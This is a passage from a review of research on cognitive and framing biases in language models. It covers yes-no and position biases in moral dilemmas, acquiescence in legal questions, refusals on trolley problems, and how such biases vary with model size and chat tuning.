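Oh and Demberg's results fit this pattern, although they did not use the formula. When the two groups in a dilemma differed only in species, reversing their order changed Llama 3.1 70B's choice in about 4% of cases. When the groups differed only in sex, it changed the choice in 76% (both figures count changes under either set of labels). The model presumably had a strong preference between people and pets and hardly any between men and women.

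The formula also points to different reasons for two models' small biases. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, where any susceptibility should have shown, yet its estimated $m$ for the word was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on just three. According to the formula, its overall bias was small because firm opinions masked a pull towards "no" and an opposing pull towards the first option, but this diagnosis is tentative because it rests on only three informative dilemmas.

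Huang tested the approach by predicting Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas before reading them. The predicted average biases were −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for the position, close to the observed −0.49 and −0.32. But the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate. The formula helps explain why a bias looks small, but this test gives little reason to trust it on a particular dilemma.

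### Answers with reasoning and in free text

Reasoning reduced the largest biases in Huang's study, moving them towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word effect in place. Luna's overall yes-no bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three reasoning settings, while its bias towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then to 0.22. GPT-5.4 mini's yes-no bias rose from +0.01 to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

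Models do not always reason when reasoning is turned on. At low effort, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99% of its answers, Sonnet 4.6 in 96.5% and Luna in 60.5%. A comparison of "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" may therefore involve two nearly identical conditions.

Huang also removed the answer code, telling each model that it had to decide and asking it to state a course of action in its own words. Two other models then classified the 23,035 answers, and both judged that the model had committed to a course in 97.5% of them. The two classifiers occasionally disagreed about whether a model had committed, but they never assigned opposite courses to the same answer. For a typical configuration, the stances from free text correlated at 0.87 with both the stances from the rating scales and the $z$ values from balanced yes-or-no questions.

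Agreement between the three methods is good evidence that the models have fairly stable stances on these dilemmas. It does not show that the stances would stay the same if the story changed, because every method used the same text for each dilemma.

### "Should" and "should not"

Researchers can also reverse a question by negating the proposal. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and had them agree or disagree with a proposal about each. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot pay for his daughter's surgery, and the proposals include "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". Disagreeing with "should not" counts as endorsing the action, so Huang's formulas apply to the results, with "agree" and "disagree" in place of "yes" and "no".

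| Models | Agree with "should" ($p_+$) | Disagree with "should not" ($p_-$) | $z$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.01 | −0.53 |
| Eight US commercial models | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.41 | −0.09 |
| Four Chinese models | 0.37 | 0.21 | −0.42 | 0.16 |

The small open models, which have one to four billion parameters, disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals in both wordings. The Chinese and US models had almost the same stance when both wordings were counted, but either wording alone would be misleading. The Chinese models appeared to endorse questionable actions more often than the US models in the "should" wording and less often in the "should not" wording.

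Elkins and Chun also report that the small models' endorsement rose from 24% to 100%, but the wordings compared differ in more than the negation. The wording that produced 100% had the form "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", which adds a goal and a condition.

"Should" and "should not" are not exact opposites, since someone who considers an action optional could reject both. Two trained annotators read 198 responses in full and found only one that called the action permissible but not required. But of the 102 responses that the agree-or-disagree score counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) did not endorse the action, and 25 of those argued against it. Nearly a third of the responses they read from small open models gave reasons that contradicted the stated decision. Much of these models' bias may therefore come from mishandling the negation when they pick "agree"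 or "disagree", which the format made them do before giving any reasons.

### Agreeing and disagreeing in legal questions

One estimate puts the effect of acquiescence in surveys of people at around 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for the same tendency, using legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version asked, for example, whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked for a "yes" or "no" answer to "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

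Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards "no", whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement, except for Llama 3.3 70B on the disagreement questions. The answers to the agreement questions fit this conclusion. GPT-4o picked the second option ("Void" in the example) 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version, but said "no" 1,977 times when asked whether it agreed with the first option.

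The disagreement questions fit less well. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times a model had picked the second option. But "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, so the right comparison is with the first option. GPT-4o had picked the first option 2,129 times and said "no" only 1,476 times. All five models said "no" less often than they had picked the first option in their neutral answers. The table shows the English results recalculated with Huang's formula for $b$, based on how often each model endorsed the first option.

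| Model | Neutral wording | "Yes" to agreeing ($p_+$) | "No" to disagreeing ($p_-$) | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% | 0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% | −0.02 |

Four models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o leans neither way. Either way of asking made all five models endorse the first option less often than the neutral question did. The same calculation gives a lean towards "yes" for all five in Polish and no common direction in German. Braun used one prompt for each version, so other phrasings might give different values.

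### Six languages and negative questions

Newer models do lean towards "no" on plain moral questions. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) analysed 1.1 million replies from eight models to questions about up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The questions included "Was what Finn did wrong?" and versions with the opposite word. Every model leaned towards "no" in every language. The average bias was −0.11, defined as half the difference between the two rates, which equals −0.22 on the scale used above. This means the models answered "yes" about 39% of the time, compared with 50% without bias.

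When the options were full statements labelled with letters, the models chose the second one about 55% of the time. They were also slightly more likely to choose the statement that repeated the question's own term, such as the one containing "wrong" when the question contained "wrong". Reversing the order of the options would not cancel this second bias, so the researcher also has to replace the term in the question with its opposite.

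The judgments varied less than these habits. A model's judgments of the stories in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.81 for two models' judgments in the same language.

Negative questions cause a more basic problem, because "yes" can mean opposite things. A "yes" to "Do you not agree with what she did?" can mean "Yes, I agree" or "Yes, that's right, I don't agree". Huang and colleagues compared the opening word of each reply with Claude Sonnet 5's reading of the rest of the sentence. A fixed rule for scoring the opening word contradicted that reading in about 3% of replies to plain questions and 31% of replies to negative ones. Checks with more reasoning supported Sonnet's reading in at least 93% of the contested replies to negative questions.

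The meaning of "yes" also varied within a single language. In English, it nearly always affirmed the positive statement in answers to "Don't you think...?" but usually affirmed the negative one in answers to "Do you not agree...?". In Japanese, six models split evenly over which statement "yes" affirmed in answer to a negative question about opposing an act. Researchers therefore cannot test for yes-no bias by adding "not" to a question and scoring the first word of the answer.

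### Refusals on the trolley problem

These calculations assume that the model answers, but models refuse or evade many moral prompts. In *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked OpenAI models, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" The reasoning model o1-mini said "yes" far more often than GPT-4o, and Pfeffer et al. concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person to save several.

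*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two newer reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, and added three rewordings. With the original prompt, GPT-4o answered "yes" in 14% of runs and "no" in 17%, and refused or gave no clear answer in the other 69%. With the wording "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", it answered "yes" in 99% of runs. About 69 points of this 85-point rise came from replies that had been refusals or unclear, and about 16 from replies that had been "no". Changing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" in the prompt made no difference.

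The two questions differ slightly in meaning, because an action can be permissible without being what someone should do. The jump to 99% is therefore not strictly a failure of invariance. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice in "Should I...?". But GPT-4o said "yes" every time in another version that kept that question and described the scenario instead of naming it. Either change alone ended the refusals, so the request for advice cannot be the whole explanation.

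The results still undermine the original conclusion about the trolley problem. GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, answered "yes" in 100% of runs with the original prompt. With the permissibility question, all four models answered "yes" at least 97% of the time. GPT-4o and the reasoning models differed mostly in how often they gave any answer.

Some of the difference remained on the footbridge problem. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man under any wording. With the original prompt, o3-mini refused in 86% of runs and answered "yes" in 2%, but when the prompt described the scenario, it stopped refusing and answered "yes" in 71%. GPT-4o mini answered "yes" to pushing in 92% of runs when asked whether it was permissible and in at most 7% with any other wording.

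Refusals can also change when the wording does not. With the same version of GPT-4o and the same prompt, the share of "yes" answers to the trolley question fell from 30% to 14% in nine days. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters but could not confirm it. In Huang's study, two dilemmas about a vet triggered refusals in several Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 refused to rate them nearly every time with thinking off, but never when it had a fixed budget for thinking. Huang excluded both dilemmas from the main analysis. If Huang had counted refusals as "no", the model's moral view would have appeared to depend on the thinking setting.

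### When "no" means doing nothing

OMIT's two questions about the injured deer form a pair like Huang's, because a model chooses to kill the deer by answering "yes" to one and "no" to the other. So $b$ is the action-bias rate minus the omission-bias rate, and Lee and colleagues' rates give −0.54 for Gemma 3 12B and +0.16 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

OMIT can therefore identify a consistent view about the deer, but it can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Gemini's action bias could likewise be a tendency to say "yes". Lee and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemma's omission-bias rate, but it could have done so without changing any preference for inaction, since reasoning also reduced Sonnet 4.5's bias towards the word "no".

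To separate omission bias from a habit of saying "no", OMIT would need questions in which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will the driver leave the deer as it is?" and "Will the driver let the friend go ahead?" Gemma 3 12B said "no", and so chose inaction, in 77% of its answers. If it also said "no" to 77% of the new questions, it would choose inaction in only 23% of them, and the habit would explain all of its apparent omission bias. If it still chose inaction in 77%, the habit would explain none of it. A result of 50% would suggest that the two effects were equally strong.

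Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both studies, and its results show that one cannot simply subtract Huang's estimate from OMIT's. At Huang's estimated bias of −0.91, the model would have said "no" to about 95% of the OMIT questions. It said "no" to about 59%, a bias of −0.17. The pull towards "no" may have been weaker in OMIT because the model had firmer views on those dilemmas or because the prompts differed. That pull could still account for all of the omission bias that Lee and colleagues measured in this model.

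Cheung and colleagues' claim of omission bias is better protected against yes-no bias, because they reworded their questions to swap which answer meant inaction, and they reported the two biases separately. A strong pull towards "no" therefore tends to hide a preference for inaction instead of inflating it. A model that answers "no" to everything chooses inaction half the time, so it appears to have no omission bias. Sonnet 4.5 came close to answering "no" to everything when Huang reran the test with question pairs in the same style. The share of pairs with two "no" answers exceeded the share with two "yes" answers by 86 percentage points. The older models that Cheung and colleagues tested had smaller yes-no biases and still showed a preference for inaction.

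## How the biases change with model size and generation

In Huang's study, neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its pattern of biases. Yet the best-known claim about stronger models is that they no longer make human errors. That claim comes from research on trick questions, which have a correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

### Trick questions and the "hyper-rational" claim

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave the same tasks to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT running GPT-4 (ChatGPT-4 below). Most of the tasks were new versions of the three puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test, with 50 versions of each:

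- Two items have a known total price, and one costs a stated amount more than the other. The tempting mistake is to subtract that amount from the total.
- Two machines make two widgets in two minutes, so how long do five machines need for five widgets? The tempting answer is five minutes, but the correct one is two.
- A colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, so when was the cave half full? The tempting answer is day 30, but the correct one is day 59.

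The researchers counted the tempting answer as an intuitive error and put all other wrong or evasive answers in a separate category.

| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 80% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

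The smallest models mostly failed in ways that people do not. GPT-1 answered one puzzle with "a lot". Babbage and curie, two of the smaller versions of GPT-3, got 15% right, but all except one of those answers were on the machine puzzle, which a model can solve by repeating the most frequent number in the question.

Intuitive errors then rose with size, reaching 70% to 90% in the davinci versions, the largest of GPT-3. A model has to partly understand a puzzle before it can make the intuitive error, so over this range the more capable models looked more biased. The largest made these errors more often than people did. The trend reversed abruptly with ChatGPT.

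Hagendorff and colleagues found the same pattern with 50 semantic illusions, questions that contain a false assumption. The classic example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. One of the new questions asked about the architect of the Sagrada Família but put the church in the wrong place. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers reset it and asked where the church is, and they counted an intuitive error only if it answered correctly. Davinci-003 made the intuitive error on 72% of the illusions and people did on 64%, while ChatGPT-3.5 pointed out the false assumption in 74% and ChatGPT-4 in 88%.

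Written reasoning explains little of ChatGPT's improvement over GPT-3 on the puzzles. ChatGPT wrote out its reasoning in 97% of its answers with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4, whereas earlier models replied with a phrase or a sentence. The researchers told both versions to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it, which eliminated the written reasoning. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. ChatGPT-4's fell from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive errors rose from 0% to 10%.

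Exposure to similar puzzles may explain more of the change. When Hagendorff and colleagues put two solved examples before each question, davinci-003's accuracy on the machine puzzle rose from 2% to 92%. Its accuracy on the doubling puzzle rose from 12% to 92% with seven examples, and on the price puzzle from 0% to 78% with 30. Each type of puzzle has a fixed recipe, such as subtracting one day from the total time, so a model that learned the recipe in training could still solve the puzzle when the numbers change. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely for the semantic illusions, which vary much more. Even on those, ten or more examples raised davinci-003's accuracy from 18% to over 64%.

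The word "hyperrational" comes from preprints of this study. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) wrote in one of them, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had learned to avoid the errors and "perform in a hyperrational manner". The journal version does not use the word. *Machine intuition*, apparently an earlier draft that covered only GPT-3.5, emphasised how closely the model's errors resembled human ones. The conclusion seems to have changed because OpenAI released better models during the research.

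"Hyper-rational" is much too strong a term for these results. Every question had a correct answer, and none tested whether a model changes its choice when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains, or whether it still prefers inaction when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped. A model could solve all 200 problems and still choose the certain option under one wording of the disease problem and the gamble under the other. The results for ChatGPT-4 therefore don't conflict with the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found in later models.

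Falling for a semantic illusion may also not always be an error. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that people often overlook a small slip to keep a conversation going. Someone who asks about Moses and the Ark probably means Noah, although correcting the mistake helps prevent misinformation.

### Beliefs and preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 16 questions from classic experiments to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. They tested a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Ten of the questions are about beliefs and have a right answer determined by logic or statistics. The other six are about preferences and have no correct answer, so the researchers used the standard theory of rational choice as the benchmark.

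They put each question to each model 100 times and classified the answers as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that most people give) or other. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study of older models, also counts correct answers with sound reasoning as human-like. By that definition, GPT-4 had the highest share of human-like answers, at 73.3%. No model made typical human errors in more than 21.7% of its answers, which was GPT-3.5's rate, so at least 51.6% of GPT-4's answers must have been correct.

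Bini and colleagues found opposite trends for the two types of question. The table shows the estimated changes in percentage points, adjusted for developer. The first row compares the older models with the large recent ones, and the second compares the small recent models with the large recent ones.

| Comparison | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like |
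|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older to newer | +41 | −33 | −23 | +27 |
| Smaller to larger | +24 | −16 | −33 | +22 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the increase in human-like preferences with model size. On the ten belief questions, for example, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. On the six preference questions, Anthropic's Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four.

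The next table gives the share of human-like answers from the four large models on each question.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferences** | | | | |
| Playing safe with gains, gambling with losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Misweighting of probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging part of a decision in isolation | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
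| Avoiding unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Impatience about immediate rewards only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| **Beliefs** | | | | |
| Ignoring sample size, question 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignoring sample size, question 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ignoring sample size, question 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignoring base rates | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Conjunction fallacy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
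| Gambler's fallacy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Confirmation bias | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| Anchoring | 0% | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| Too much certainty about estimates | 49% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Overrating one's own performance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Gemini shows the strongest contrast between beliefs and preferences. It gave human-like answers to none of the belief questions and to 81% of the preference questions on average. Llama averaged 48% on belief questions and 49% on preference questions, so not every large recent model shows the contrast.

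The first preference question is the closest to the disease problem. In one version, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure extra $500 and an even chance of an extra $1,000. In the other, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first version and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini did the same every time, even though both versions appeared in one prompt with an instruction to treat them separately. Llama took the sure option in both versions.

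Bini and colleagues define the rational choice on this question as the cautious one, so they would classify a model's answers as "other" if it gambled in both versions, even though those answers would be consistent. This did not affect the four large models, because none of them gambled in both versions.

The trend toward more human-like preferences also does not extend to every bias, so little can be inferred from it about any particular preference. GPT-4 and Llama showed no loss aversion, which for GPT-4 is broadly consistent with the weak loss aversion that Ross and colleagues measured. No large model misweighted probabilities the way people do, although Claude and Gemini did not answer that question rationally either.

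The evidence is also thinner than the number of answers suggests. The 4,800 answers in the comparison of older and newer models on preferences come from eight models and six questions, and the 100 answers for each of these 48 combinations are usually almost identical. In the table above, 20 of the 24 shares for preferences are exactly 0% or 100%. If a model changes its answer to one question, its average moves by about 17 percentage points. Bini and colleagues group their standard errors by question to allow for the similarity between answers, but this method is unreliable with only six groups.

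Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models know more statistics and that training on human feedback brings their preferences closer to people's. They did not test either explanation.

### Forecasts and investments

Bini and colleagues also ran two experiments from economics on the six models that could read charts. In the first, a program generated a series of numbers with the rule

$$x_t = \rho\, x_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

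where $\epsilon_t$ is random noise and $\rho$ (rho) measures how long the effect of a shock lasts. When $\rho$ is 0, the latest number tells you nothing about the next one. When it is 1, the latest number is the best forecast. The models saw a chart of 40 numbers and forecast the next ones. The researchers then calculated the value of $\rho$ that the forecasts implied.

People tend to overestimate $\rho$, treating temporary changes as lasting ones. The smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) did the same, while the larger ones were close to the true value when forecasting one step ahead. But the larger models overestimated $\rho$ when they forecast five steps ahead, or when the prompt told them what kind of rule had generated the numbers.

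In the second experiment, the models saw charts of 1,000 stocks and decided how much of a fixed sum to invest in each. The researchers calculated a visual salience score for each stock, an average of its daily returns that gives more weight to the days that stand out visually. People invest more in stocks with high scores. Bini and colleagues report that the score influenced larger models in a more human-like way, and they count this as further evidence of human-like preferences.

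Adding up their estimates gives a coefficient on the score of about −0.030 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, −0.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, −0.011 for GPT-4o and −0.002 for GPT-4. In both families the bias was reversed, and it was weaker in the larger model. Only the larger Claude model had a clear bias in the human direction, with a coefficient of +0.017, compared with about 0 for the smaller one. A positive effect of size can therefore mean either that a reversed bias shrinks towards zero or that a human-like bias grows.

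Newer models still make mistakes on some questions of belief, such as Grander and colleagues' questions about how common a word or letter is. Whether an error concerns a belief or a preference therefore does not fully predict whether it disappears.

### Sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Bini and colleagues tested only two model sizes per developer. Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models, including seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Psychologists helped them write 220 scenario templates covering eight biases. A program filled in each template in 25 ways and presented each version at five levels of detail. The models answered in their own words, and another program inferred their choices from the options they mentioned and the tone of the surrounding words.

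The table below gives the share of answers that were biased, whereas Knipper and colleagues report the share that were not. "Availability" is judging by ease of recall, "representativeness" is judging by stereotype, and "prospect theory" here means giving too much weight to a possible loss. The average covers all eight biases.

| Qwen2.5 model | Framing | Anchoring | Availability | Prospect theory | Representativeness | Average |
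|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 70% | 44% | 36% | 59% | 57% | 57% |
| 1.5B | 87% | 44% | 51% | 63% | 53% | 54% |
| 3B | 65% | 44% | 32% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 7B | 64% | 42% | 20% | 38% | 53% | 39% |
| 14B | 64% | 30% | 7% | 36% | 61% | 34% |
| 32B | 40% | 28% | 5% | 34% | 60% | 31% |
| 72B | 44% | 24% | 2% | 37% | 60% | 31% |

The average bias score falls by almost half as models get larger. Availability bias almost disappears, but representativeness bias does not improve. Anchoring hardly changes up to 7 billion parameters and then declines. The framing score stays at about 64% from 3 to 14 billion parameters and drops at 32 billion.

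Knipper and colleagues conclude that the benefits of size level off above 32 billion parameters. The Qwen average is the same at 32 and 72 billion, which fits this conclusion. But Qwen2.5 is the only family in the study that allows this comparison between models built on the same base, so the conclusion depends largely on one pair of models. They also say that 56% of the improvement occurs between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, which would leave a substantial 44% for larger models.

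Their headline figure for size, 39.5%, needs even more caution. The abstract says models above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", while the conclusion says by up to 39.5%. The number matches the gap in percentage points between the most biased model in the study, Qwen2.5 0.5B (57.3%), and the least biased, OpenAI's o4-mini (17.8%). This gap cannot be attributed to size, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o4-mini, which is also a reasoning model.

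Larger models were sometimes more biased. Google's Gemma 2 gave biased answers to 71% of the framing questions at 2 billion parameters, 84% at 9 billion and 59% at 27 billion. For representativeness, the figures were 49%, 73% and 56%. This rise and fall resembles the pattern in the OpenAI series, where models became capable enough to make the human error and later models avoided it. The scoring could also produce this pattern, because Knipper and colleagues count answers unrelated to the question as not biased. A small model that can't follow a scenario and gives an irrelevant answer can therefore score better than a larger one that follows it and gives the biased answer.

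### What counts as framing in the size series

Larger models do better on framing questions, but this does not mean that they obey invariance. In Knipper and colleagues' example of a framing question, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is the correct choice because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, which a model can find by subtracting 11 from 100. This question tests whether a model converts two figures to the same scale, whereas the disease problem tests whether it changes its choice when the wording changes.

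The result therefore fits Bini and colleagues' finding that larger models do better on questions with a correct answer. It is also consistent with the switch from caution to gambling that they observed in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because a model could easily convert a mortality rate into a survival rate and still prefer the sure option only when it is described as a gain.

Knipper and colleagues' prospect-theory questions are harder to reconcile with Bini and colleagues' results. In their example, a player can take 100 coins for certain or accept an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so the researchers count taking the sure 100 as biased. The larger Qwen models chose such answers less often than the smallest ones, which looks like a move away from human preferences. But taking the sure 100 could reflect ordinary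 caution, so models that do it less often are not necessarily more rational.

The scoring may also explain why representativeness does not improve. One example describes two people, one in overalls and boots and the other in a shirt and dress trousers, and asks which is the therapist and which is the electrician. The researchers score a model as biased if it picks the person in the shirt as the therapist, because they regard both people as equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are some evidence of a person's job, so that choice is reasonable if the model has to pick one. Larger models may keep giving this answer because they have learned the association between clothes and jobs well.

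### Separating size from everything else

Isolating the effect of size would require models trained on the same data and tuned in the same way. Models from the same open family come closest. Bini and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B and 70B have similar architectures and training data, so a difference between them is better evidence about size than most comparisons of commercial models. The within-family comparisons in OMIT, where omission bias fell with size in all three open families, have the same advantage. Even within a family, the developer may have tuned the smaller model differently.

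For commercial models, even the order of sizes can be uncertain. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published the size of either. GPT-4o came out a year later and scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (88.7 against 86.5). If it was more advanced in some respects, this comparison mixes size with generation. Most of the sizes they list for the Claude and Gemini models are also unofficial estimates. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to reproduce the behaviour of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which further complicates comparing the two.

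Models of the same size can also differ as much as models of very different sizes. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT-3.5 is a version of davinci-003 tuned for chat, so the two are probably about equally large. But davinci-003 answered 5% of Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles correctly, and ChatGPT-3.5 answered 59% correctly. In Knipper and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5 32B gave biased answers to 40% of the framing questions, compared with 18% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size from the same developer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason gave biased answers to 31%, while Qwen2.5 72B, which is about ten times as large, did so for 44%.

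A new generation can improve on one bias and get worse on another. Between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, biased answers to framing questions fell from 41% to 30%, but a tendency to read good or bad intentions into ambiguous situations rose from 23% to 33%. The average over all eight biases stayed at about 26%. Parameter count cannot explain these changes because the two models are the same size, but the comparison does not show which part of the training was responsible. The same is true of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, which are also equal in size, though Meta increased the training text from about 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) between them.

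Newer models have also had more opportunity to learn the tests during training. All 16 of Bini and colleagues' psychology questions come from published experiments. The anchoring question is based on the 1974 wheel-of-fortune experiment, which asked people to estimate the share of United Nations members that are African countries. GPT-4 answered it rationally every time, but it may simply have learned the correct share in training. On Malberg and colleagues' new budget scenarios, GPT-4o was more strongly anchored than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

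The split between beliefs and preferences could come from familiarity with the tests, if models remember the correct answers to the belief questions and people's usual choices on the preference questions. In that case, the split should shrink when the same models answer new versions of all 16 questions.

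## Comparing models before and after tuning for chat

The gap between davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5 on trick questions suggests that later training can matter as much as size. Researchers can study the effect of later training more directly by putting the same questions to a base model and one or more tuned versions of it. All the versions share the same size and initial training text, so if a bias appears only in a tuned version, those two factors cannot fully explain it.

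### Three versions of Llama 3.1

Cheung and colleagues used this design in their fourth study to look for the source of the omission bias and yes-no bias they had found in chat models. They compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chat model showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not.

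Centaur is the most informative of the three models because it went through extra training, like the chat model, so extra training alone does not produce the biases. The difference comes from what the training rewarded, since Centaur learned to predict what participants in experiments chose and the chat model learned to give the answers people want from an assistant.

Maximilian Maier, one of the paper's authors, blames the biases on the common practice of tuning models towards answers that people rate highly. He argues that such ratings are not enough to detect inconsistent advice. This is plausible, because someone who rates a single cautious "no" cannot see that the model would also answer "no" to the reverse question. However, the study did not test this explanation, because it did not vary the ratings. The paper says only that the biases "likely arise" from tuning for chatbot applications.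 The comparison covers just one model family.

### Getting a base model to choose

A base model may continue a dilemma without answering it. When Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) first tried their questions on base models for *Instructed to Bias*, the models kept producing more questions.

They therefore ended each prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "Option 1" and "Option 2". These probabilities can mislead, because a model may find "Option 2" a likely phrase after "Answer:" whatever the question was. To correct for this, the researchers compared each probability with the one the model gives when it sees only the word "Answer:". In simplified form, the score of an answer $a$ is

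$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{P(a \mid \text{question and "Answer:"})}{P(a \mid \text{"Answer:"})}$$

Suppose that after the full question, the model gives "Option 1" a probability of 3% and "Option 2" a probability of 5%. After "Answer:" alone, it gives them 1% and 4%. The scores are the ratios of these probabilities, 3 and 1.25, so Option 1 counts as the model's choice, although Option 2 had the higher raw probability.

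Itzhak and colleagues read the tuned models' choices from the generated text. The two methods could give different results for reasons unrelated to bias, but this is less of a concern because applying the correction to tuned models led to similar results in a small check.

### Decoys, certainty and belief

*Instructed to Bias* tested three biases. One is the decoy effect, a shift towards one of two options after someone adds a third that is clearly worse than that option. In one example, Brand 1 is a phone that costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and Brand 2 costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Adding a third phone that costs more than Brand 2 and has a lower rating, though no lower than Brand 1's, should not affect the choice between the first two, but it makes people choose Brand 2 more often.

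The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over a risky one with a higher average value. Suppose people choose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and separately between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. Both chances are four times as high in the second pair, so under expected utility theory even a very cautious person should choose the same prize both times. But people tend to choose the $4,000 gamble in the first pair and the sure $3,000 in the second.

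Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The argument "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but it sounds more convincing than the same argument in made-up words.

All scores run from −1 to 1. For decoys and certainty, the score is how much more often the model chooses the option that the manipulation should favour. For belief bias, it is how much more often the model judges an argument correctly when the believability of its conclusion matches the right answer than when the argument uses made-up words. The table gives separate scores for decoys that should favour the more expensive product and those that should favour the cheaper one, and for valid and invalid arguments.

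| Model | Decoy, dearer | Decoy, cheaper | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Davinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Davinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
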